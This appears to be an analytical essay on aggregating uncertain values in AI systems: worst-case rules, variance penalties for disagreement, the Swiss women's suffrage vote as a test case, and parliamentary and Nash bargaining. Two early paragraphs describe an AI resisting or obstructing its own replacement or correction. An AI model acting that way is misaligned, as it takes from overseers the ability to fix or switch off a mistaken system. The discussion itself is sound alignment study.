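A designer can use the worst-case rule to limit an AI's effects. The designer lists the utility functions that might be right and sets the zero point of each to the result expected if the AI shuts down. The AI then maximises the lowest expected score, so it acts only if no function's expected score falls below zero. If the list contains a utility function and its exact opposite, any gain on one is a loss on the other, so the AI can do nothing useful.

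Learning can make the worst-case rule less cautious. Suppose either of two functions might be right, and each assigns 5 to its own best action, 0 to the other function's best action, and 3 to a compromise. If the AI can first make an observation that points to the right function 75% of the time, acting on it has an expected value of 3.75 whichever function is right. This is more than 3, so the rule recommends making the observation and acting on it instead of compromising.

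One of the listed functions may be a mistake, and people may later notice and build a new AI without it. The mistaken function would count the replacement as a loss, so the old AI may have a reason to prevent it or to get the mistake copied into the new system. Setting the zero points carefully gives some protection, because the expected future without the old AI already includes the replacement. Allowing the replacement therefore doesn't push any score below zero, whereas obstructing it would lower the score of any listed function that the new AI would have served. The protection disappears if the new AI's values aren't on the list.

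Wei Dai raises a similar concern about Armstrong's approach in the comments on *Defeating Goodhart*. An AI that stays permanently unsure of people's values could waste enormous resources on things they don't want. It might also hinder people from working out their values, because once they had, they would want to switch it off or change it. Armstrong accepts that the uncertainty would never fully resolve, but thinks a known loss may be better than the likely failure of maximising the wrong thing.

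Outside such designs, how strongly the penalty favours inaction depends on how the system scores inaction. In February 1971, 65.7% of Swiss men who voted supported letting women vote in federal elections. Suppose a reward system had scored this reform as +1 for each supporter and −1 for each opponent, with the existing law at zero. The mean would have been 0.31 and the variance 0.90, so with λ = 0.5 the reform would have scored −0.14 and lost. It would have needed about 71% support to pass, or 81% with λ = 1, and under the worst-case rule a single opponent could have stopped it.

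The existing law was as divisive as the reform. If each man had given 1 to the option he preferred and 0 to the other, both options would have had the same variance and the majority would have decided. A designer can therefore remove much of the status quo bias by scoring inaction like any other choice, though this gives up the safety the zero point was meant to provide.

Scoring inaction properly would not have saved votes for women in 1959, when most voters opposed the reform. The panel was also the wrong one, because it excluded the women asking for the vote. A penalty computed from today's opinions doesn't account for people changing their minds later. It also blocks divisive changes that later generations would have regretted, and the scores alone don't distinguish those changes from votes for women.

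Letting groups decide locally is a partial answer. The canton of Vaud approved women's suffrage for its own elections on the same day that Switzerland rejected it nationally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that when an AI system has little effect on outsiders, groups that disagree can each run their own. Separate systems would also be less bland. An assistant trained to avoid whatever anyone dislikes will tend to write cautious, forgettable prose, but people don't all need to like the same poem. A penalty for disagreement is easier to justify for decisions that people have to share.

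### Who chooses the value systems?

Every version of the proposal requires someone to decide which value systems are plausible, and the cautious rules make that choice more important. Suppose 99 value systems score an action at 8, and the designer adds one that scores it at 0. The mean falls from 8 to 7.92. With λ = 0.5, the penalised reward falls to 7.60, and the worst-case score falls to 0.

The result also depends on how theories are counted. A designer who lists five variants of utilitarianism and one of Kant's theory gives utilitarianism five votes, unless the variants share a single weight. Exact duplicates don't affect the worst-case rule, but it is extremely sensitive to new entries. Excluding fanatical views therefore protects the result most under this rule, but the designer's own judgement also has the most influence there.

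One response is to look for principles that everyone already accepts, such as human rights, or would accept under fair conditions. Robinson regards this as a useful first step that rarely settles everything. People can disagree about what fair conditions are, what anyone would choose under them, and how much a hypothetical agreement should count. She suggests choosing between the methods by comparing their moral risks, or how badly each could go wrong. She also quotes Baum's warning that society has many aggregate ethical views, depending on how one combines individual views, and that some could have catastrophic consequences.

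### If there are no true values to miss

The expected-value objection assumes that one value system may be right and that probabilities can express how likely each is to be right. Steiner denies that a person has one true set of values, so he sees no need for an AI to average rival models of those values as if one model were true. He calls the usual picture, in which a proxy drifts away from a person's true values, "Absolute Goodhart". In his alternative, "Relative Goodhart", one can only compare inferred values with each other.

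On this view, wide disagreement between models of a person's preferences is a sign that the idea of those preferences is ceasing to make sense, rather than an estimate of error. Steiner doesn't expect to find exceptionally good outcomes beyond that point. This is a reason for caution that doesn't require a probability for each model. But it applies to different models of one person. Two people on opposite sides of a political dispute may both have clear preferences, so their conflict doesn't show that the idea of a preference has stopped making sense.

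Steiner also thinks an AI should resolve disagreements between models in a way that people approve of. People's preferences about how to interpret their preferences would then have to guide the choice of λ too, so the designer couldn't choose λ on technical grounds alone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject preferences as the target for alignment. People base their preferences on values, norms and reasons, and preferences also change with context and under social pressure. An annotator who marks an answer as harmful is usually judging it by a standard, not reporting a personal wish. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others.

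They expect people to agree on such standards more easily than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. Where people don't agree, they suggest using standards that people would hypothetically accept, but Robinson's doubts about hypothetical agreement apply to this suggestion. The danger is greatest when a system seriously affects outsiders, because then the parties can't simply separate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument doesn't rule out a disagreement penalty. They distinguish the rule a system uses to combine judgements from the standard that makes its decisions right. A penalty could be a useful rule of thumb for finding actions that people can accept, even if disagreement isn't bad in itself. It would then be justified if it led to decisions that met the negotiated standards.

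### Settling conflict by trade

A decision-maker could resolve a conflict between values through bargaining instead of treating it as a reason to avoid the action. Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the decision-maker follows the result. He presented this as a metaphor that was probably not exactly correct. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a small group of delegates has something to offer in a deal.

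Suppose theories A and B are equally credible and disagree about two decisions. In the first, A assigns a value of 10 to its top option, and B assigns a value of 1 to its own. In the second, A assigns 1 to its top option, and B assigns 10 to its own. In both decisions, each theory assigns 0 to the other's top option.

| How the system decides | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| A gets its way on both decisions | 11 | 0 |
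| A and B trade | 10 | 10 |
| Variance penalty on each decision, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance penalty on both decisions together, λ = 0.5 | 10 | 10 |

The penalty works badly when it is applied to each decision separately. On the first decision, A's choice has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, which gives a reward of −7.5, while B's choice gets about 0.4. The system therefore picks the choice that matters less, and it does the same on the second decision. Applying the penalty to both decisions together leads to the same outcome as the trade. The plain average does too, but only if the two theories' scores share a unit.

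Bargaining doesn't need a shared unit. The best-known rule, the Nash bargaining solution, multiplies the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal and picks the option with the largest product. Here the trade gives 10 × 10 = 100, and letting A win both gives 11 × 0 = 0. Multiplying all of A's scores by 1,000 would multiply every product by 1,000, so the rule would still pick the same option.

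If the only decision is a single yes or no, the delegates can't trade because they have no second issue on which to concede, and without a common unit they can't show that one side has far more at stake. The learning agents in Ecoffet and Lehman's Nash voting had this difficulty, and did better when they were uncertain about later decisions.

The result also depends on what happens if talks fail. A party that can threaten the others, or that already has most of what it wants, can demand more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that theories of fair agreement often require a fair starting position for this reason. If the starting point had been Swiss law in 1959, the men would have begun the talks with every federal vote.
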